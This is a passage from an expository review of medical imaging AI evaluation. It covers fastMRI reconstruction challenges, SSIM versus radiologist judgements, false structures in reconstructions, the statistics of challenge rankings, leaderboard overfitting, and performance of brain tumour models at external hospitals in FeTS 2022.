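At fourfold acceleration with all the coils, the four SSIM scores were nearly identical, but three of the seven radiologists ranked one entry best and the other four ranked it worst. Knoll and colleagues conclude that the images were probably equally good, as the SSIM scores indicated, and that the radiologists were expressing personal taste. This seems right for overall image quality, which is what the organisers had asked about.

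But the four entries also had errors in common. At fourfold acceleration, a small osteophyte (a bony outgrowth) under one patient's cartilage was invisible in all four reconstructions. At eightfold, a tear in the meniscus (the cartilage pad in the knee) was hard to see in all four. Ranking the finalists against each other won't reveal an error they all share, whether a formula or a radiologist does the ranking. Knoll and colleagues add that older methods might have lost the osteophyte too. They also found, reassuringly, that a metal implant, which disturbs the image around it, did not cause problems in any of the eightfold finalists' reconstructions.

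### The 2020 brain results

The second challenge drew on 7,299 brain scans, of which the organisers withheld the complete data for 894. Eight groups sent in 19 submissions. A neuroradiologist picked six cases per track, including tumours, strokes and the after-effects of surgery, and six radiologists ranked the top three entries by how well they showed the disease, with the complete scan beside them for reference. The averages came out as follows, with 1 the best possible rank:

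| Track | Team | SSIM | Radiologists' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| Eightfold | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Other scanners (fourfold) | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
| | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

AIRS Medical, a South Korean company, led every track in both SSIM and radiologists' ratings. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best rating from the radiologists. This is evidence for SSIM, but it comes largely from one strong team. The SSIM scores of ATB and Neurospin differed by 0.001 or 0.002, and the radiologists preferred the entry with the lower score.

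The radiologists also agreed with each other less when the entries had similar SSIM scores. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.457 in the fourfold track, 0.386 in the eightfold track and 0.781 in the other-scanner track, where the SSIM gaps were widest. SSIM therefore seems good at separating clearly better images from clearly worse ones.

A rank also doesn't show whether an image is good enough to use. All three eightfold finalists scored above 0.94, yet several radiologists said they would accept none of the eightfold images. All five teams in the table trained their networks to maximise SSIM or a variant of it, and some participants felt this produces smoother images than radiologists want. The eightfold images taken after contrast injection were visibly too smooth in all three entries.

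### False structures with high scores

Researchers often call false structures in a reconstruction hallucinations. The term usually covers both invented structures and real ones that the program has removed. Muckley and colleagues show three examples from the 2020 finalists:

- In the fourfold track, Neurospin's program drew a blood vessel that wasn't there, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal.
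- In the eightfold track, ATB's program added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with fluid, and blurred the edge of a tumour.
- In the other-scanner track, ResoNNance's program created a false sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a false vessel.

All three images had high SSIM scores. In other cases, a program turned an abnormality into a normal-looking groove or vessel. That may be the most dangerous kind of error because it gives the radiologist no reason to look again, whereas with ordinary blur the radiologist can at least see that detail is missing.

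In 2020, the organisers knew of no automatic way to count such errors, so they reported examples rather than a rate. The challenge shows that leading programs made these errors, but 18 selected cases can't show how often the programs would make them in a hospital.

### What went wrong on other manufacturers' scanners

In the Transfer track, where teams had trained their programs only on Siemens data, many did much worse on the 211 GE scans than on the 118 Philips scans, mainly because of a difference in the raw files. MRI scanners collect extra samples along each line of k-space. Siemens and Philips machines save these samples in the raw file, but the GE machines had removed them. Muckley and colleagues had seen this difference alone lower a program's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 if nobody adjusted for it. The GE scanners also produced FLAIR images with a different type of contrast.

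The low scores therefore don't prove that the networks failed to learn anatomy in a way that carries over between manufacturers' scanners. A hospital would see bad images either way, but an engineer can fix a file-format problem quickly once someone notices it. The winning team first converted all data to a consistent format, which may have helped it here.

Beauferris and colleagues' challenge tests a different equipment change. Teams train their programs on scans from a 12-channel receiver coil, and the organisers test them on scans from both 12-channel and 32-channel coils. The volunteers were presumed healthy, so this test can't show whether a program loses signs of disease when the coil changes.

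### Higher SSIM without better cancer detection

van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, tested whether gains in SSIM bring gains in diagnosis. They collected prostate scans of 1,535 patients from three Dutch hospitals and kept 306 for testing. They removed data to imitate faster scans, reconstructed the images with a network, and then had a second network search them for likely cancers. The score for detection was an area under a curve that plots the share of cancers found against the number of false alarms per patient.

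| Images | SSIM | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scan | 1 | 1.58 |
| Fourfold, no network | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| Fourfold, with network | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Eightfold, no network | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Eightfold, with network | 0.67 | 1.12 |

Removing data made detection worse, and the reconstruction network failed to restore it. Detection was slightly better with the network than without it at both speeds, but the differences could be due to chance. At one threshold, the detection program caught 84% of patients with likely cancer on both complete and fourfold-accelerated images, but the share of other patients it correctly cleared fell from 75% to 54%.

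The result is better evidence about the limits of SSIM than about whether fast prostate scans work. The team had no raw scanner data, so it simulated k-space from finished images and could not use data from the separate coils, which matter a great deal. Van Lohuizen and colleagues deliberately did not retrain the detection program, which had learned only from complete scans, because radiologists don't retrain for each new technique. But a change in texture that a person would ignore may cause a program to make errors. When a radiologist compared 30 pairs of images, agreement with the program about which had changed was low at fourfold acceleration and moderate at eightfold (kappa of 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 is perfect).

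### Test data that make the task too easy

Simulating k-space from finished images can also inflate a program's score. Scanners often pad the edges of k-space with zeros before making an image, which gives it more pixels and a smoother look. Suppose a scanner measures 256 lines and pads them to 512. A researcher who turns the finished image back into k-space and keeps 128 of the 512 lines will call this fourfold acceleration. If those lines all lie near the centre, as they often do, they are half of the 256 lines the scanner measured, so the true acceleration is only twofold.

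In 2022, Efrat Shimron and colleagues used the term "implicit data crimes" for evaluating reconstruction methods on data with hidden processing. They tested compressed sensing, an older learning method and a neural network on data with different amounts of this processing, including zero-padding and image compression. All three methods looked better as the processing increased, and in some cases the error appeared 25% to 48% lower than it should have been. Researchers can make this mistake unintentionally because the files seldom come with a warning about the processing.

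The criticism applies to some uses of BraTS but not to the fastMRI challenge, whose organisers released raw measurements and advised against deriving them from finished images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Magnetic Resonance Image Reconstruction* (Kui, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists BraTS as one of the three common public datasets for reconstruction research and cites a dozen papers that use it. The BraTS organisers resample the scans and remove the skull, which does no harm when the task is to outline a tumour but makes the images a poor substitute for the data a scanner records. Van Lohuizen and colleagues limited the damage by working out which part of k-space the scanner had measured and accounting for the padding when they applied their undersampling pattern.

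### Small changes in the input

Vegard Antun and colleagues showed in 2020 that imperceptible changes to the measurements could cause obvious errors in the images that several networks produced. Some networks gave worse images when they received more measurements. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) summarise the mathematical part of that work in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* as showing that such instabilities are not rare.

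Antun's team searched for the most damaging change, which ordinary noise is very unlikely to match, and critics usually reply that nobody tampers with a scanner. Muckley and colleagues concede that some of these changes are unrealistic, but they still regard false structures as a real concern because the 2020 entries produced them without any tampering. In 2021, Mohammad Zalbagi Darestani, Akshay Chaudhari and Reinhard Heckel found that older methods without training were also vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes, so the weakness is not unique to trained networks. In their tests, methods with better overall scores also recovered small details better, which supports using scores like SSIM, at least for comparing methods whose quality differs clearly.

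More recently, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, made the tampering look less artificial by designing changes that resemble random noise but still cause false structures. Because these changes are deliberate, they show that such errors can occur, but not how often they will.

### Reader studies of faster scans

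The best evidence for learned reconstruction comes from studies in which radiologists make diagnoses from the images. In 2020 Michael Recht and colleagues at NYU published an interchangeability study of knee MRI, which Muckley and colleagues cite as validating fourfold acceleration for clinical use. Radiologists disagree even about ordinary scans, so an interchangeability study measures how much more they disagree when one of them reads the accelerated images. Suppose two radiologists reading standard images disagree about a tear in 10% of patients, and this rises to 11% when one of them switches to accelerated images. The increase is one percentage point. The researchers call the two kinds of scan interchangeable if the increase stays below a limit they set beforehand.

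This test comes much closer than SSIM to measuring what a hospital needs to know. A program can miss an occasional subtle finding, such as the lost osteophyte, and still change very few diagnoses. But the NYU result applies only to knee scans at fourfold acceleration, not to brain scans or eightfold acceleration.

Mai and colleagues describe a comparison of a two-minute brain protocol with a ten-minute one in 66 emergency and hospital patients. Two neuroradiologists reached the same main diagnosis with both protocols in 65 patients. The fast images were noisier and more distorted, but patients had less time to move. In the remaining patient, a tiny spot that might have been a fresh stroke was harder to see on the fast scan, partly because its slices were 5 mm thick instead of 4 mm. One miss in 66 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%, so a much larger study would be needed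 to show that the fast protocol reliably detects small strokes.

Many reader studies are also prone to bias. Mai and colleagues assessed 57 of them and found a high risk of bias in how 23 selected patients. They also found a high risk in how 22 tested the reconstruction, for example because readers scored the fast images while they could see the reference images.

*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) describes modern methods as moving from research into widespread clinical use. Siemens, for instance, sells a learned reconstruction program, Deep Resolve Boost. Iagaru and colleagues cite an evaluation of it on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and at least as good as the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. However, the evaluation also found new artefacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences and a less clear view of the hippocampus, brainstem and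 cerebellum. In two patients, bright areas in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed that nothing was there.

Both sets of figures can be right, because most artefacts don't prevent a diagnosis and a brain examination includes several sequences that radiologists can check against each other. The case also shows that a general rating of image quality is not enough, because a radiologist may rate a clean image highly even if it contains something false.

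SSIM is still useful for checking such products. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (2025) reports an average SSIM of 0.959 for another commercial program, DeepFoqus-Accelerate, and readers had noticed artefacts in the few images with low scores. A low score is a good reason to inspect an image, even though a high one doesn't show that the image is safe.

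### Newer ways to find false structures

Since lesions disappear in the average over a whole image, one remedy is to stop averaging. Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, developed a method called sFRC that compares a reconstruction with the complete scan one small patch at a time:

1. It splits each patch into bands, from coarse shapes to fine detail.
2. It measures how well the two versions of the patch agree in each band. The coarsest bands nearly always agree, and the finest are mostly noise and nearly always disagree.
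3. It finds the band at which agreement drops below a set level. If this happens too early, in the middle bands, it flags the patch as a possible false structure.

The developers set the cut-off using either patches that experts have confirmed as false or imaging theory. A stricter cut-off finds more false structures but also flags more good patches, so a person still has to review the results.

A method like this suits a challenge, where the organisers hold the complete scans, but it can't protect a patient who has only had the short scan. Other methods try to work without a reference image. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, estimate which regions of a network's output are prone to false detail. Iagaru and colleagues estimate how large a false detail could be without conflicting with the measurements, whatever program produces the image. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*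 suggests giving radiologists a map of uncertain regions beside the image. Mai and colleagues have a good objection to relying on such maps, because a network that removes a lesion may report little uncertainty in that place.

Researchers have also looked for scores that better match radiologists' opinions. Noordman and colleagues cite a comparison by Mason and colleagues in which three less common measures, including visual information fidelity, matched radiologists' ratings better than SSIM did. Beauferris and colleagues now give visual information fidelity the same weight as SSIM in their ranking. Tang and colleagues, whose work Mai and colleagues review, trained networks on radiologists' own rankings. The networks correctly predicted which image an expert would prefer 75% to 79% of the time, while the radiologists agreed with each other 62% of the time. The images had artificial defects,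 though, so the networks may do worse on real reconstructions. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024) warns that no measure responds to every kind of artefact, which leaves researchers free to pick one that makes their method look good.

Even a score that matches radiologists' preferences may not show whether an image preserves what they need for a diagnosis. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain reconstruction and found only 18 that recorded both a similarity score and a reader assessment on the same data. None reported how well the score's ranking matched radiologists' diagnostic judgements. These counts are minimums, because most of the information came from abstracts, but they suggest that the field has rarely checked the measure it relies on most. Among the four largest families of method, false structures came up most often in studies of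 generative networks (39%), but only 11% of all such studies used readers. In studies of self-supervised networks, which can learn without complete scans, false structures came up in 47%, and none used readers.

Researchers are starting to ask radiologists more specific questions than which image they prefer. In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026), two radiologists judged whether an image was good enough for a definite diagnosis or the patient would need another scan, without knowing which method had produced it. This is more useful than a preference, but radiologists can still make the wrong diagnosis from an image that looks good enough.

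The fastMRI organisers could improve their leaderboard with little extra work by calculating SSIM inside the fastMRI+ boxes as well as over the whole image. These boxes already mark thousands of abnormalities in the knee and brain scans. In a 30 × 30 pixel box, the erased lesion from the earlier calculation would lower SSIM by about 0.16, compared with 0.0015 over the whole image. Detecting a false vessel outside the boxes would still require a patch-by-patch search like sFRC.

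## Whether the top-ranked algorithm is the best one

An algorithm can top a leaderboard because it is the best one, because the organisers' ranking rule favours it, because the test set happens to contain patients it does well on, or because its developers tuned it to the test. The fourth condition, a reliable ranking, holds only if the last three explanations are unlikely.

### Turning scores into ranks

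In a segmentation challenge, a program gets a score for every patient. Organisers can average each program's scores and rank the averages, or they can rank the programs on each patient separately and average the ranks. Here are made-up Dice scores for three programs on five patients:

| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Patient 2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
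| Patient 3 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Patient 4 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Patient 5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average score | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Average rank | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

B has the best average score, and A has the worst because it failed on patient 5. But A has the best average rank, since it comes first on the other four patients and can't rank lower than third on patient 5, however bad its outline. A also wins if the organisers use the median score instead of the mean. None of these rules is wrong, because the better algorithm depends on how it will be used. A hospital that worries about occasional gross failures should prefer B, while one where a doctor checks every outline might save more time with A.

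Averaging ranks also lets other entrants affect the order of two programs. Suppose P beats Q on three of five patients. If they are the only entrants, their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, and P wins. Now suppose a third program enters, does worse than both on those three patients, and falls between Q and P on the other two. P's average rank becomes 1.8 while Q's stays at 1.6, so Q wins, although neither program's output has changed.

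BraTS used average ranks from 2017 to 2020. According to *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification* (2021), the 2020 organisers ranked each team on 166 patients, three tumour regions and two metrics, which makes 996 rankings per team. Ranks can combine Dice, which has no unit, with HD95, a distance in millimetres. Since 2023 the rule has differed between BraTS tasks. That year, the organisers of the task on children's tumours still ranked teams patient by patient, with only 24 test patients (*BraTS-PEDs*, 2024), whereas the meningioma organisers ranked teams on each of six measures and averaged the six ranks. CheXpert could not rank models patient by patient, because an AUC is calculated across a group of patients.

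### How easily winners changed in older challenges

The founding study of this problem is *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, by Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018). They collected 150 challenges with 549 tasks, all held by the end of 2016. They also asked the organisers of the 2015 segmentation challenges for every entry's score on every test case, and re-ranked the entries in 56 tasks under different rules.

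In one task, the entry in tenth and last place moved to first when the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance between two outlines, was replaced with its 95th-percentile version, HD95. In some tasks, changing how patients' scores were combined changed almost every team's rank. A few tasks had images outlined by several people. Across 13 comparisons between these annotators, switching from one to another changed the Dice ranking in 15% of cases and the HD95 ranking in 62%.

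The team also found that entrants could cheat by not submitting their worst outlines, which raised their average because many organisers ignored missing results. Of the 419 losing entries, 25% would have come first if they had left out the cases where they scored below 0.5, which a person could often spot by eye.

Readers could rarely check any of this because organisers published so little. For the median task, they reported 62% of the 53 details that Maier-Hein and colleagues considered relevant. They explained their ranking method for only 36% of tasks and reported a statistical test for 6%.

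The test sets of that period had a median of 20 cases. In Reinke and colleagues' later survey the median was 102, which should cut the random error in an average score by more than half. The 2018 figures therefore probably overstate how unstable the rankings in a large recent challenge are. But adding patients doesn't remove the effect of the ranking rule. If A fails on one patient in five, it will win under one rule and lose under the other however many patients there are.

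Practice has improved since then. From 2018, the MICCAI conference required anyone proposing a challenge to fill in at least 90% of a list of 40 design details. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, released challengeR, free software for testing how stable a ranking is. They illustrate the need for it with two simulated challenges that rank five algorithms in the same order, so a leaderboard showing only places would look identical for both. Each algorithm is clearly better than the next in one challenge, while in the other all the scores come from the same random distribution and the order is pure chance.

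*FUGC* (2026), a challenge on outlining the cervix, used challengeR to help choose its ranking rule. Choosing a rule using an earlier edition's results is safer, because organisers who compare rules on the current entries are also choosing between possible winners.

### How precise an average score is

A test set is a sample of patients, and another sample would give a somewhat different average. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, use the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval:

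average ± t × SD / √n

Here SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary between patients, n is the number of patients, and t is close to 2 unless n is small. If the Dice scores of 100 patients have a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval extends about 2 × 0.15 / √100, or 0.03, on either side of the average. A program that averages 0.85 could plausibly have a true average between 0.82 and 0.88. If researchers repeated the test on many new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. To halve the interval's width, they would need four times as many patients.

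The precision of an AUC for a rare finding depends mostly on the number of patients who have it. CheXpert's test set has 500 studies, but only 29 are positive for consolidation. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.93 for consolidation has a confidence interval of roughly ±0.065. The leaderboard's average over five findings is more precise, but the top ten entries were within 0.003 of each other, which is probably too close to tell them apart.

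Two programs can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably, because they are tested on the same patients. Suppose one scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80 on three patients and the other scores 0.88, 0.58 and 0.78. Both vary a lot from patient to patient, but the first is always better by 0.02. A paired comparison looks at the difference on each patient, so most of the variation between easy and hard tumours cancels out. The standard deviation of the difference is

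√(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

where r is the correlation between the two programs' scores. With 100 patients and both standard deviations at 0.15, the 95% interval for the difference is ± 0.042 if the scores are unrelated, ± 0.024 if r is 0.67, and ± 0.009 if r is 0.95. Whether a lead of 0.01 means anything therefore depends on how alike the two programs are, which a leaderboard of averages doesn't show.

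### Testing a whole ranking

Bootstrapping tests how much a ranking depends on which patients are in the test set. If the test set has 100 patients, a computer draws 100 times from it at random, putting each patient back before the next draw, so some patients appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It ranks the algorithms on this new set, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often each algorithm comes first.

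In the example with five patients, about a third of such samples leave out patient 5. Program A has the best average score in all of those samples, so it would win about a third of the time despite coming last on the real test set. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that the algorithm ranked first by Dice score reliably kept first place in only 21% of their 56 tasks.

BraTS uses permutation tests to compare teams in pairs, swapping two teams' results on randomly chosen patients. In the 2020 task on uncertainty, described in *QU-BraTS* (2021), teams shared a place if the test found no significant difference between them. This is fairer than ranking them by a difference in the third decimal place, but it doesn't prove that they are equally good, because the test may have included too few patients to detect a difference.

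Munk, Cerri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*, used both methods for FOMO25, a challenge in which teams adapted general brain MRI models to three tasks. They grouped the teams into tiers and advise readers to rely on the tiers instead of exact ranks. Only FOMO2JOMO reached the top tier of the track where every team used the same data for initial training. But each of the three tasks had a different winner, and the team that was best at detecting strokes came joint last at outlining meningiomas.

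FOMO2JOMO's average Dice score for meningiomas was 0.095, far too low for clinical use. The organisers had deliberately made the task hard by supplying only 23 labelled training cases, from India, and testing the programs on Danish patients. But a rank only compares entrants with each other, so a program can win by a wide margin and still be useless for one of its tasks.

### How often claims of improvement may be false

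Researchers also claim improvements outside challenges, usually by comparing their method with older ones. Christodoulou and colleagues checked all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference and found that only one gave confidence intervals. More than half gave no measure of variation. The team estimated the missing standard deviations from the average Dice scores, using a formula they had checked on 56 earlier challenges. In the 77 papers with enough information, the median confidence interval was 0.03 wide, while the median gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01.

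This comparison isn't paired, so it doesn't show that the claims were wrong. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the paired formula to estimate the chance that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first or better. For example, if two methods' mean Dice scores differ by 0.01 on 100 patients, with standard deviations of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.67, the chance is about 21%. Getting it below 5% would take about 400 patients.

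| | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the calculation | 43 | 131 |
| Median test set, among papers with one | 500 images | 62 images |
| Chance of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Chance of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

Classification papers did worse than segmentation papers despite their larger test sets, because each image is scored only as right or wrong, whereas an outline can be partly right.

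A paper above the 5% line may still be correct, so these figures don't mean that 86% of classification claims are false. The team also had to assume a correlation between the methods' results, and for segmentation it used 0.67, a value from an earlier challenge with 19 entrants. A new method is often a small modification of the old one, which would make the correlation higher and the risk lower, but the team reports that its conclusions held when it raised the correlation to 0.82. The formula can also understate the risk, because it accounts only for luck in the choice of patients, and researchers may try many versions and publish the best.

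Regulators are stricter than conferences about reporting uncertainty. André, Heitz and colleagues note in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals for AI devices. In their tests on 24 tasks, the number of cases needed for a trustworthy interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the metric and how researchers combined the scores.

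### Tuning to the leaderboard

A team that submits repeatedly can overfit to the leaderboard without access to the answers, because each submission is another chance at a lucky score. Suppose it uploads 20 equally good versions of a program to a server that scores them on 100 patients. If the standard deviation is again 0.15 and the versions' scores correlate at 0.95, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 0.006 above the versions' true level. That could move the team up several places at the top of a close leaderboard.

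Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, deals with this by splitting the test set in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the competition, but their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics competition in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

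*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a way to protect the public leaderboard too. The method shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so the team can't learn from tiny random gains. When Blum and Hardt tried it on the entries to a real Kaggle competition, it gave nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle's, because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

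A hidden test set that accepts few submissions gives medical challenges similar protection. FOMO25 allowed unlimited validation submissions, and teams made 322, but each team could submit only once per task and track to the final test, so they could not use the test scores to choose between versions.

This protection weakens if organisers keep the same test set for years, because developers learn a little about what works on it from each published score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a reasoning benchmark whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024. CheXpert's organisers used its 500 test studies for nearly four years. The labels are now public, so developers can tune their models to them.

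In practice, overfitting to a public leaderboard is usually slight. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Most showed little or no overfitting, and where the best entries did overfit, their accuracy was typically less than one percentage point lower on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) gives a more worrying picture, but it highlights the competitions with the largest gaps, which are weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

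This reassurance may not extend to medical images. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues found five with unusually large gaps. One had not split its cases at random, three had small test sets, and one had 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, but medical challenges rarely have even 1,000. However, a BraTS team gets only two attempts at the final test, so it has little opportunity to overfit.

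In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) looked at eight Kaggle competitions in medical imaging. They compared the gap between the winner and the entry at the edge of the top 10% with the noise, measured as how much the change from public to private score varied between entries. In five competitions the noise was larger than the gap, so the winner may have been no better than an entry many places below it. The winner stood out from the noise in only two competitions, on COVID-19 and on outlining nerves.

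In the eighth competition, on outlining pneumothorax, scores dropped between the public and private test sets by more than the winner's lead. Varoquaux and Cheplygina interpret this as overfitting, though a harder private set could also explain the drop. Their noise estimate is also somewhat too high for judging the final ranking, because it includes random error from both test sets, but only the private set decides the winner. Even so, their analysis suggests that chance is a bigger problem than overfitting in these competitions.

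Their review also found that, among 478 studies that used brain images to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages, those with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. Small studies can get high scores by luck, and researchers are more likely to publish those scores, but larger studies also include more varied patients, who are harder to diagnose.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend test sets of at least several hundred patients and preferably thousands. They also favour requiring a new method to win by a margin set in advance, because a large enough test set can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. For example, with 10,000 patients and two very similar programs, a Dice gap of 0.001 could be statistically significant without making a noticeable difference to any patient.

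### What a rank still tells

Some winners are clearly better than their rivals. In *TriALS* (2026), a challenge on outlining liver lesions, the winner on contrast-enhanced CT came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, on every metric and at every test centre.

Other challenges have less certain winners. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a challenge on finding early cancer in the oesophagus. The winner came first in 60% of bootstrap samples and the runner-up in 30%, but under another metric the runner-up came first in 58%, so a hospital could reasonably choose either. Often the top one or two places are secure, while the order in the middle of the table is close to random. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) reports this pattern for an eye-scan challenge, where the first two teams were clearly separate but those from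 third to ninth overlapped.

Repeated wins are also good evidence that a program is better than its rivals. If five programs are equally good, each has a 1 in 5 chance of winning one challenge but a 1 in 125 chance of winning three that use separate test sets. nnU-Net's developers came second in BraTS in 2018 and first in 2020, against dozens of teams, which is hard to attribute to luck. The many later successes of other teams using nnU-Net are weaker evidence, because a popular package gets more chances to win. AIRS Medical led all three fastMRI tracks in 2020, which is convincing for the same reason, especially as the radiologists' judgments agreed with the SSIM scores.

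A hospital choosing software can use a ranking to rule out the weakest entries. It should give little weight to the exact order of the leading models and test them on its own patients' scans, since results often differ more between hospitals than between those models.

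## How challenge models perform at other hospitals

The fifth condition is that a model works at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. External validation is a test of the model on patients from such a hospital. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

### What differs between hospitals

Hospitals use different scanners. The brightness of an MRI image has no fixed unit, so the same tissue can have a value of 300 on one machine and 900 on another. Developers usually rescale images to correct for this, but noise, sharpness and contrast still differ. In the fastMRI track that tested programs on data from other manufacturers' scanners, a difference in the raw files was enough to lower some programs' scores sharply.

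A new scanner can also make a model miss patients without changing its AUC. Suppose a model gives two diseased patients scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and three healthy ones 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the hospital flags everyone who scores above 0.5. If another hospital's scanner lowers all five scores by 0.2, the order stays the same and the AUC is still 1, but the model misses one diseased patient.

Hospitals also choose their own scan settings, known as the protocol, including the thickness of the slices. A scanner averages the signal across each slice. A tumour 3 mm across fills at most 60% of the depth of a 5 mm slice, so its contrast with the surrounding tissue is at most 60% of what it would be in a thin slice.

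Scanners, protocols and patients usually all differ between hospitals, so the effects of the scans are hard to separate from those of the patients. *External Validation of a Previously Developed Deep Learning-based Prostate Lesion Detection Algorithm* addressed this by studying men who had a prostate MRI at an outside hospital and then another at the researchers' own hospital. Any difference between a man's two results must come from the scans, unless his disease changed in between. The algorithm's results on the outside scans were modest, but better where the diffusion images, which show how freely water moves through tissue, were of higher quality.

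Patients differ between hospitals in age, body size and other illnesses. For example, disease of the small blood vessels causes bright spots on FLAIR images in many older people, and a program trained mostly on younger patients may mark these spots as swelling around a tumour.

A hospital's mix of disease affects a model's score even when the model's accuracy for each kind of patient is the same everywhere. Suppose a model finds 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones. Its sensitivity would be 88% at a hospital where 80% of tumours are large, but about 71% at one where 30% are large.

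Finally, doctors refer patients for different reasons. In *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, Hall (2026) reports that a program had an AUC of 0.813 in 600 men but a significantly lower one in men under active surveillance, whose prostate cancer doctors are monitoring instead of treating. One likely reason is that the men in this group without dangerous cancer often have a mild one, which makes them harder to distinguish from men with dangerous cancer than healthy men would be.

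### 41 programs at 32 institutions

The largest test of challenge programs at other hospitals is the 2022 edition of FeTS (Federated Tumor Segmentation), a challenge that grew out of BraTS. Maximilian Zenk and colleagues published the results in July 2025 in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. The organisers sent 41 programs to 32 institutions on six continents so that the scans could stay on site. Twenty-four of the institutions had supplied no training data. The test covered 2,625 patients, compared with 570 in the BraTS 2021 test set.

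Only five of the programs were new entries to this part of FeTS, and the other 36 came from BraTS 2021. Both groups of entrants had trained on the same 1,251 cases, but only the FeTS entrants knew which of 23 sites each case came from.

Most programs did well at most institutions, and the best-ranked one had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most of them. For comparison, two experts outlining the same tumour typically have a Dice score of about 0.83, averaged over the three tumour regions.

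But scores dropped at several institutions, mostly for the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. Even where the median was high, the best program sometimes failed badly on individual patients. These failures occurred both at institutions that had supplied training data and at new ones, so a change of hospital can't explain all of them.

The organisers looked at some of the worst cases and found recurring mistakes:

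- Programs marked bright areas caused by another disease as swelling around the tumour.
- They missed small enhancing spots that were separate from the main tumour.
- They marked tissue as enhancing although it was already bright before the contrast injection.
- They marked seemingly random areas near the enhancing tumour as dead tissue.

The best-ranked program relabels small enhancing regions as dead tissue, which raises BraTS scores. This may have contributed to the missed spots, but the organisers did not test it.

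The leading programs had nearly the same average score at any one institution, but each program's average varied much more between institutions. A hospital would therefore gain more from knowing whether these programs work well on scans like its own than from picking the winner.

The BraTS 2021 entries also took the top six places, and the best three FeTS entries came seventh, eighth and ninth. This ranking doesn't show that designing for new hospitals is useless, because hardly anyone tried it. None of the five teams developed a method that used the information about sites. Only one program, which came ninth, adjusted itself to each new hospital's images, by recalculating some of its internal averages from them.

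The good median is encouraging because BraTS entrants had not designed their programs for such a wide range of hospitals. But the test was easier than clinical use because every patient had all four MRI sequences from before surgery, and the hospitals prepared the scans in the standard BraTS way.

The reference outlines may also have favoured the programs. The organisers asked the new institutions to have experts correct draft outlines made by three programs trained on BraTS data, one of them nnU-Net. As in the BraTS metastasis task, any mistakes left uncorrected would favour programs that make the same ones. The drafts could therefore have hidden part of the drop in performance at new hospitals, and they make the programs look too good in the comparison with two experts' agreement.

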